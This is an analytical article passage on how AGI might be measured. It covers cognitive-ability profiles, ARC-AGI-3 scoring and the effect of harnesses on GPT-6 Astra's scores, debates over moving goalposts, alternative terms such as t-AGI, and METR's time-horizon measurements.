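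The two lists of ten abilities only partly overlap. Knowledge counts for a tenth of the total score in *A Definition of AGI*, but DeepMind's taxonomy treats it as one part of memory. Attention and metacognition are separate faculties only in DeepMind's list. *A Definition of AGI* also counts speed, which DeepMind leaves out because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though DeepMind recommends measuring it separately. A faster chip could therefore raise a system's AGI score without improving any of DeepMind's ten results.

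Building the profile still requires combining many task results into one result for each faculty. DeepMind's researchers suggest either pooling the task results or using a statistical model that estimates ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They also treat a result below the human median on any faculty as a significant weakness, which in effect applies the lowest-score rule.

Even an average within one faculty can hide large changes on individual questions. Reynolds describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the typical comparison, the overall score changed by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions moved by almost seven points on average, some up and some down. Neither a total nor a profile would reveal these changes to someone who needs reliable answers to particular questions.

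A profile is also harder to use than a single score, because an investor or legislator who wants one threshold has to turn ten numbers into a yes or no. Reynolds accepts a weighted total as a description, but argues that a decision may need limits that high scores elsewhere cannot offset. In his example, a law firm is considering an AI research assistant, and a high score in mathematics does not make up for a legal citation that nobody can trace. The firm can set a separate limit for such citations and still use an average for everything else.

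### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

A profile is only as good as its tests, which psychologists designed and checked on people. Repeating a list of digits backwards tests a person's working memory. The same task may test little more than careful copying in a language model, because the model has the whole list in its input while it answers.

Khoja and Hiscott give a real example from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people work out what is missing from a grid of shapes. AI models did worse than most people when they received the puzzles as images. When they received the same puzzles described in words, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Someone who saw only the first result would have blamed poor reasoning, but the models mostly had trouble seeing the puzzles. Testers can deal with this problem by varying the format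 and checking whether the result changes.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) asks whether applying the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence to language models is a category error. It hypothesizes that the models' scores on human tests will have little connection with their actual performance, especially on tests of acquired knowledge.

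Some evidence suggests that abilities do not group together in AI as they do in people. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) measured how models' results on four benchmarks varied together. Among models from March 2023 to March 2024, a single dimension accounted for 92% of the variation. Among models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering, it accounted for only 64%. The later group contained four models, so Krakauer treats the change as provisional. If it is real, a list of abilities that suits one generation of models may not suit the next.

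Reynolds adds that Ilić and Gignac found no interpretable set of broad abilities beneath their general factor, and broad abilities are the layer of CHC that Hendrycks and colleagues use. He also cites a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, in which language models ranked in a different order on questionnaires designed for people than they did by their behaviour on corresponding tasks. For sexism and racism, the two orders were opposite. Because those questionnaires measure attitudes, they are weaker evidence about tests of ability.

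The best reply is that CHC can be useful without describing how machines work. Reynolds distinguishes several possible uses. CHC can serve as a checklist that keeps a test from consisting entirely of, say, mathematics and coding, which requires only that people care about the abilities listed. Treating the scores as measurements of a capacity inside the machine, or using them to predict performance at work, requires evidence from machines. Used as a checklist, CHC shows that GPT-5 could not recall yesterday's conversation, but not that fixing this would improve the model's reasoning, which one might expect because human abilities depend on each other.

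*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a related distinction between CHC theory and its use in testing AI. Psychologists developed the theory with no stake in whether a particular AI counts as AGI, which gives it some independence. But AI researchers chose how to adapt and weight the tests and what score counts as success, and they should disclose these choices instead of relying on the theory's reputation.

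### Whether external memory counts

GPT-5's zero for memory storage greatly affects its score under the stricter rules, so it matters whether GPT-5 deserved it. Developers can give a model a file for notes or add a record of earlier conversations to its input. A system with such tools might recall an address that a user mentioned that morning, which is one of the tasks Hendrycks and colleagues list.

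They call such workarounds "capability contortions". One is to put a long history into the input, using working memory as a substitute for long-term storage. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and in their view fails for tasks that build up weeks of context. Another is to search a database, which can supply facts, but they argue that it cannot replace a lasting memory of the model's own experience that improves with use.

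DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, would test what a system achieves regardless of how it does so, and would include any tools built into it. Their reasons are partly practical, since companies often do not reveal how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. They acknowledge the drawback that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

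GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the harness let it keep its reasoning between moves, which shows how much retained reasoning can affect a score. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard test deletes this reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions. But remembering what was tried a few moves ago in a game is much easier than remembering what was learned last month, so this result doesn't settle the argument about long-term storage.

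It is reasonable to test a model with or without its notes, as long as whoever makes the claim says which they did. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can learn from experience should take the notes away, just as a psychologist would take away a patient's diary, but an employer should leave them in. Ana and Bruno's system was bad at keeping track of promises over several weeks, and a calendar might fix most of that. They could test this by giving it one and counting the broken promises after six weeks. A calendar would help much less with its other weakness, learning a new procedure by watching a colleague, because much of what the system would have to remember is hard to write down.

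## Reading test results as progress toward human level

GPT-6 Astra, whose ARC-AGI-3 score depended heavily on whether it could keep its reasoning, also prompted the best-known claims that AGI had arrived. When OpenAI released it in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang of Nvidia then posted that "AGI has arrived" and, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, mentioned 400,000 GPUs, the chips Nvidia sells for AI, "coming online next". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold. The figure that spread with the claims was Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so judging them requires knowing what that percentage measures.

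### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games. *Schema* (2026) reports that 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used by ARC Prize for its own evaluations, and 55 are private and used for competitions. Each game appears as a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out by trial and error what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win. Later levels combine what they have learned into harder puzzles.

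For each level that a system completes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The launch rules give no bonus for beating the baseline and give later levels more weight, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Only actions that change the game count, so a system can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

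Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3. A system matches the baseline on the first, takes twice as many actions on the second and doesn't finish the third. Its score is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 0%) ÷ 6, or 25%, although it completed two of the three levels. The squaring also makes improvement look sudden, because a system that halves the number of actions it takes quadruples its score until it reaches the baseline.

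### What 100% means for a person

To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested 458 people from the general public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. It first used the second-best player as the baseline, then switched to the upper median of the first-time players who completed the level. If five people finish a level, the baseline is the third-lowest number of actions among them, regardless of how many others gave up.

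An average person would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the scoring rule makes a figure near 48% plausible. By definition, half of those who finish a level score at or below the baseline. The squared penalty sharply lowers the scores of the slow ones, and those who don't finish get zero. The Algorithmic Bridge's claim that humans reliably score over 90% is hard to reconcile with this rule.

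ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each game. A typical person may not be able to solve them all. On LessWrong, *momom2's Shortform* called the launch comparison between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get a striking result. The complaint is fair about the human figure, which is 100% because of how ARC Prize selected the games, but less fair about the AI figure, because the models of that time were bad at these games.

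### From under 1% to 99.9%

In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their runs to find out why the scores were so low. In one game, Opus had identified by its sixth move that one action turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. GPT-5.5 misidentified a game about key combinations as the arcade game Breakout. In a third game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The assumption happened to work on that easy level but caused Opus to fail the next one.

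The scoring rule made these results look worse. Opus solved the first level of a game about mirrored movement but failed to complete the second, and it scored 0.15% for the whole game. But a simple count of completed levels would also have been low.

Scores then rose quickly. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July. Two weeks later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for that model. The Algorithmic Bridge had extrapolated the trend in July and expected AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, but saturation took about two months.

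Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second one, the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra with the adapter and maximum reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, but found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The rise in scores therefore probably came mostly from models understanding more games, and less from their playing the same games in fewer actions.

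Astra with the adapter beats the median successful player at these games, but a comparison with the median can't show whether it beats the best players. The comparison also leaves out cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that two players can be equally efficient without having learned the same thing. A person and a model may both finish a level in 20 moves, but one understood the rule while the other had a wrong idea that happened to work, as with Opus's teleporting click. Luck probably doesn't explain most of Astra's success. In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for recording objects, rules and planned moves, and it kept succeeding on later levels, where a wrong idea would usually have failed.

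The models may also have had trouble seeing the games, because they receive the grid as text, whereas people look at a coloured picture. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception affects scores on ARC-AGI-3 more than planning does. ARC Prize, however, concluded from tests with Duke University that reading the grid was not the obstacle, because a harness built by hand for one game took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on that game but left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one. But the harness could have done some of the reading for the model. If perception was a large part of the problem, the scores of under 1% were weaker evidence about learning than they appeared.

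### A model or a whole system

In July, before Astra, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The standard harness deletes reasoning after every action, so the model had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

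In its spring analysis, ARC Prize listed a failure to carry lessons from one level to the next as a weakness of the models. But at least for OpenAI's models, the test software was causing some of that failure.

Retained reasoning may not explain the whole effect, though. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, including "none", where it scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. If the model did no hidden reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to preserve, and its handling of long conversations must account for much of the difference. With the standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little (17.5%). Perhaps a model that does all its thinking in visible notes loses less when the harness deletes hidden reasoning, but nobody seems to have tested this.

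ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because they serve different purposes. The standard one is better for comparing different companies' models. The adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. It is also closer to the conditions under which people played, since they kept their memories between moves. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which supplies all the necessary information.

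Two models' scores are comparable only if both come from the same harness, whichever one that is. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise from 7.8%.

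The choice of harness also changes which newer model scores best. The figures below come from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists no harness for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but that figure is so far above the model's standard score that it almost certainly came from the adapter.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
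| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points on the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead with the adapter. No model has saturated the benchmark under the standard conditions.

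A harness can also contribute strategy. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%, without any change to the models. Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which biased the scores somewhat upward. Even so, the models evidently had abilities that the standard test did not show.

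But Zeng and colleagues also supplied the idea of playing like a physicist, and working out how to approach an unfamiliar game is part of what ARC-AGI-3 tests. In terms of Chollet's measure, they added to the system's priors. Chollet rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings available to every customer if the tester reports them and the cost. By this rule Astra's 99.9% is legitimate, but anyone who repeats it should say that Astra achieved it with its adapter.

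A headline figure may also be the best of several runs, so it matters how many there were. Astra's six adapter runs scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the highest score came from the "high" setting, not the maximum. The Next Web reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort, while the published page gave 99.99%. The difference hardly matters here because all six scores are near the ceiling, but on a benchmark where rival models are two points apart, picking the best of six runs could change which model ranks first.

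### The two earlier versions

In Chollet's original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most approaches did poorly on it for five years. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but uses puzzles that combine several rules. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that o3, which had scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting, scored only 3% on the new version. The average person scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

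The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5%, and in the December 2026 contest results, four teams passed 85% with systems that ran without internet access. The first version of ARC-AGI lasted about five years, the second a little over a year, and the third less than six months if one accepts the adapter.

The human figures for the older versions have the same ambiguity as those for ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. Ten workers tried each puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 99% of cases. An AI that scored 80% would have been well above the average worker but well below ten workers combined, so the date when AI "reached human level" on ARC-AGI-1 depends on which comparison is used.

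### Whether the goalposts moved

Some people see this history as a series of excuses, in which test designers respond each time AI passes their test by producing another and announcing that AGI is still some way off. ARC Prize has given them some grounds for complaint. It introduced its human data for ARC-AGI-3 by saying "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human", and called the data "the receipt" for its claim that AGI had not arrived. Astra then learned the games in fewer actions than the median successful player, and ARC Prize said it was not calling Astra AGI.

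ARC Prize replies that, when it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It still defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the benchmark's 135 grid games cover only a small part of that. The games are also predictable, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn to do. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which is more cautious than saying that Astra is not AGI.

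The other reading is that each new test exposed a condition that the last one had left out. ARC-AGI-1 left out puzzles with several interacting rules, and ARC-AGI-2 did not require the test-taker to explore and find the goal. Systems that had mastered one version often did not do well on the next without much further progress, which suggests that the additions were not just excuses. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and memory settings explain only part of that gap. Some later models show the same pattern. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

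The timing also matters, because moving the goalposts means changing the standard after seeing the results. ARC Prize previewed ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, months before the best contest entry on ARC-AGI-2 reached even 24%, so it is very unlikely to have created the third test to deny AI a victory on the second.

The second reading therefore fits ARC-AGI-3 better, but a low initial score still doesn't measure how far away AGI is. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and AI can't, so AI is bound to score badly at first. Better evidence is how hard such tasks are to find and how long AI remains unable to do them. If designers searched widely and found none, that would be strong evidence that AI had matched people.

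ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize hopes to launch in early 2027, may be harder to defend as a test of human-level intelligence. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create genuinely new ideas. If a random sample of the public can pass it, it will add another ordinary human ability to the list. If only unusually inventive people can pass, ARC Prize will have changed the comparison group, and failing the test will not show that a system is below human level by the earlier versions' standard.

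### Astra on the other proposed tests

AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed, and says that none is generally accepted. It cites evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. Newer models usually keep their predecessors' abilities, but not always. The Next Web reports that, in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, Astra did worse than the model it replaced on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts.

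The table sets several of the proposals beside the evidence about Astra at its release.

| Proposed test | Evidence about GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Beats the human baseline with the adapter, falls short of it with the standard harness |
| Imitation Game | From earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | From earlier GPT models only |
| Making coffee in an unfamiliar house | Not taken; it would need a robot |
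| Nilsson's employment test | Not taken; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench |
| OpenAI's charter definition | Open |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Partial evidence on a few of the ten |

OpenAI's own definition is among the open ones. EconoTimes noted in an October 2026 article on Astra's two scores that OpenAI had published no result for the model on GDPval, its own benchmark of tasks from real occupations. Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than its predecessor on another benchmark, which weights tasks by economic value. This doesn't prove that Astra fails the charter's standard, but a score on grid games is poor evidence that a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

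The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, responded to Huang with ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI will be able to do at the end of 2027. They count success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Two tasks are to follow a new film and a new novel well enough to discuss the characters and their motives. Others are to write accurate short biographies, write legal briefs without invented cases, learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and produce over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The most ambitious are to write prize-worthy books and screenplays and to make prize-worthy scientific discoveries. The last is to turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

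There is good evidence about Astra on the last of these, since OpenAI used it to formalise and verify a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. However, this was a single proof, and the task requires doing the same for arbitrary proofs. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to learning video games, although its games are much simpler than commercial ones. The Navier–Stokes proof might count as a prize-worthy discovery, but a more capable internal model found it, so AGI Society warns against crediting it to Astra. A company's systems may together be able to do eight of the ten tasks even if no single system can do eight.

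For biographies and legal briefs, the main question is how often Astra makes things up. In OpenAI's own test, the rate was 4.2%, while Artificial Analysis found 51% on its knowledge benchmark, down from 92% for the previous model. The two tests evidently measure different things, and neither involves writing a brief. To find out whether Astra can do this work, somebody would have to give it the actual tasks and, for books and screenplays, find judges who could agree on what deserves a prize.

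In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that Astra looked like a genuine advance but that success on ARC-AGI did not prove AGI. He was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, something he had urged on the field for years, and said the key question was how robust this ability was. He expected it to work best where a computer can check the answer and to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. Unlike the argument over whether AGI has arrived, this is a prediction that further tests could prove wrong.

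## Naming an ability by its tasks and conditions

Marcus's prediction about Astra can be proved wrong because it concerns particular kinds of task. Critics of the words "human-level" and "general" want people to describe all of AI's abilities in terms of particular kinds of task, and have proposed several replacements.

### The case against the broad words

To "taboo" a word is to ban it from a discussion so that everyone has to say what they mean by it. Some people who worry about dangerous AI want to taboo "human-level intelligence". They argue that the phrase makes real abilities too easy to dismiss. Someone can dismiss a system that explains jokes well because it can't invent a salsa recipe, or one that wins at the board game Diplomacy because it doesn't beat the best players. A system could fail both tests and still be dangerous. The phrase also suggests that the human average is an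 important threshold for AI, though it is hard to see why an IQ of 100 should matter more than one of 95 or 107. Listeners may assume, too, that a human-level system must be conscious.

Broad words can distort forecasts too. Suppose somebody in 2019 believed that only an AGI could make a realistic five-minute video of a person talking, and that AGI was 50 years away. They would have concluded that they didn't need to worry about fake videos for 50 years. Asking directly when AI could make such a video would have avoided this mistake.

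The longest argument for more specific goals comes from Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- Researchers use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Vague concepts make for bad science, because nobody can say which result would refute a claim.
- Definitions look purely technical but contain judgments about which abilities are worth having.
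- Goals catch on because of money, fashion or luck, not merit.
- Researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- The people whom AI affects, and experts from other disciplines, have little say in choosing the goals.

They recommend using "highly specific" language, pursuing many goals instead of one, and involving more people in choosing them. Specific language clearly helps with the first two traps. It helps less with the fourth, because a goal can be both specific and bad, as in one of their own examples, the pursuit of top scores on popular benchmarks.

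Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that researchers should simply define AGI better. They grant that Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps and that others may too. But they argue that people want AGI as a goal largely because it offers a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They add that the words "intelligence" and "general" encourage hype however carefully a paper defines them. The claims about Astra in September support the point about hype, since Brockman and Huang used the term "AGI" without defining it. If the field does want a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is at least as vague as AGI, and people could just as easily agree on the words while meaning different things.

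Their argument is about goals, so someone who accepts it still needs another reason to change how we describe existing systems. A laboratory could also keep AGI as its goal while reporting specific abilities.

### What the replacements specify

Some replacements name a job. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "automated coder" for an AI that could do all of an AI company's programming in place of its staff. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, mentions a forecast of "near-full AI R&D automation", the automation of nearly all AI research and development, in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky proposed PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", because he thought AI of this kind could transform the world whether or not it was general. People can check whether AI has reached such a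 milestone by looking at who does the work, although they would first have to agree on what counts as "near-full".

"Medical superintelligence", a phrase Microsoft has used, names a field instead of a job, so it is less specific than it sounds. Medicine includes diagnosing illnesses from written notes, operating on people, and persuading a patient to keep taking tablets. A system could be better than every doctor at diagnosing from notes and still be unable to operate. The name therefore has the same problem as "superintelligence", within a smaller field.

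Other replacements describe how a system works. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to AGI, refers to how quickly a system learns. They warn that comparisons with people limit testing to what people do. However, they require a system to learn to outdo humans at every human task, which nobody can check without a human baseline for each one. They also set no minimum speed, so a system that took a year to learn bookkeeping could qualify as well as one that took an hour. The term usefully directs attention to learning, but its claim is otherwise as broad as that of AGI.

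The mathematician Terence Tao doubts that current tools can achieve true AGI, and suggests calling what they have "artificial general cleverness". The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* explains that he means the ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised methods, which may rely on chance, raw computing power or training data. This label is still broad, since it keeps the word "general" and doesn't specify which problems. Test scores alone also can't show whether it applies, because a clever system and an intelligent one could get identical results. But Tao adds that such methods work especially well when strict checks filter out wrong answers. This suggests a testable prediction, that AI should do better at work a computer can check than at work that needs judgment.

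| Proposed name | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A job | How much it may cost |
| Near-full AI R&D automation | A job | How much people may still do |
| Medical superintelligence | A field | Which medical tasks, and which doctors it must beat |
| t-AGI | Experts' working time | Which cognitive tasks, and how many are "most" |
| (t,n)-AGI | Working time and the size of the group | Which tasks |
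| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Fast learning | How fast, and which tasks beyond human ability are useful |
| Artificial general cleverness | Partly improvised methods | Which tasks, and how well it must do them |

### Experts with limited time

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed the term t-AGI for a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time *t* for each task. This makes AGI a scale instead of a single threshold, and Ngo gave examples of what a system would have to do at each point on it.

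| Experts' time | Some of the tasks on which the system must beat them |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising objects in pictures, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, blurring an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, learning the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, developing an app, reviewing a scientific paper |
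| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The scale stops at a year because Ngo thinks people can nearly always divide longer projects into shorter parts. He chose time as the measure partly because staying coherent over a long period is hard even for people, and because training a system on long tasks takes more computing power and more time. The limit *t* applies only to the experts, and Ngo deliberately left open how much computing power the AI may use.

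The scale would clear up part of Ana and Bruno's disagreement. Their system's trouble keeping promises over several weeks counts against calling it a 1-month AGI, but not against calling it a 1-hour AGI. They would still have to agree on which tasks to include, because "most cognitive tasks" is as vague here as in Levels of AGI.

Ngo extended the scale to groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of *n* people who work together for time *t*, and by "superintelligence" he usually means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year. Even when *n* is 1, the extended scale is stricter than the original, because a (1 hour, 1)-AGI has to beat every individual, while a 1-hour AGI only has to beat most experts.

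### How METR measures a time horizon

METR also describes an AI system's abilities by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure with colleagues at METR, which has tested many systems.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI system's time horizon. METR hires people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed, though it uses estimates for some tasks. It then runs the AI system on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

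Suppose a system has even odds of completing a two-hour task, and its odds halve whenever the task gets twice as long. Its odds are then two to one for a one-hour task and four to one, or 80%, for a 30-minute task. The system therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If this pattern held for very short tasks, its 99% horizon would be about 73 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

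A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster. A system's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

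METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it into shorter ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Repairing a complex program may be a long task, because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### Why a time horizon is not a t-AGI level

A system with a one-hour horizon is not necessarily a 1-hour AGI, because the two measures cover different tasks. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while Ngo's include diagnosing patients and negotiating. A 16-hour horizon on software tasks does not show that a system can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly, an example Marcus gives in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds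 of valuable work.

If somebody measured horizons in many fields, they could use them to estimate a system's level of t-AGI. Suppose a system has horizons of 40 hours, 8 hours, 1 hour, 10 minutes and 1 minute in five equally important fields. Its horizon is at least an hour in three of the five, so by this measure it is a 1-hour AGI if "most" means more than half, but only a 10-minute AGI if "most" means at least four fifths.

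The thresholds differ as well. Ngo compares the system's performance with that of experts, while METR uses experts only to measure how long each task takes. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard in any case, because the main problem with this kind of AI is unreliability.

The 50% standard has some basis in how people perform under a time limit. If a task takes two hours on average, roughly half of the people who succeed take longer. Someone who has to stop after two hours will finish only about half the time, or less often if some people would never finish. On METR's tasks, a system with a 50% horizon of two hours does about as well as a typical professional with a two-hour limit. This does not meet Ngo's requirement of beating *most* experts. The match also matters little to an employer, because a person who runs out of time can usually finish the next morning, while GPT-5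 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon.

### The latest figures

The table combines figures from METR, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR has changed its set of tasks over the years, so small differences between the figures mean little.

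| Model | Release | 50% horizon on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 to 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

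The last figure comes from METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. In 2025, METR estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The figures for 2026 are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that its tests contained few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long people take to do them instead of measuring it. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added longer tasks to deal with this problem.

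Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of the tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, it found that the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

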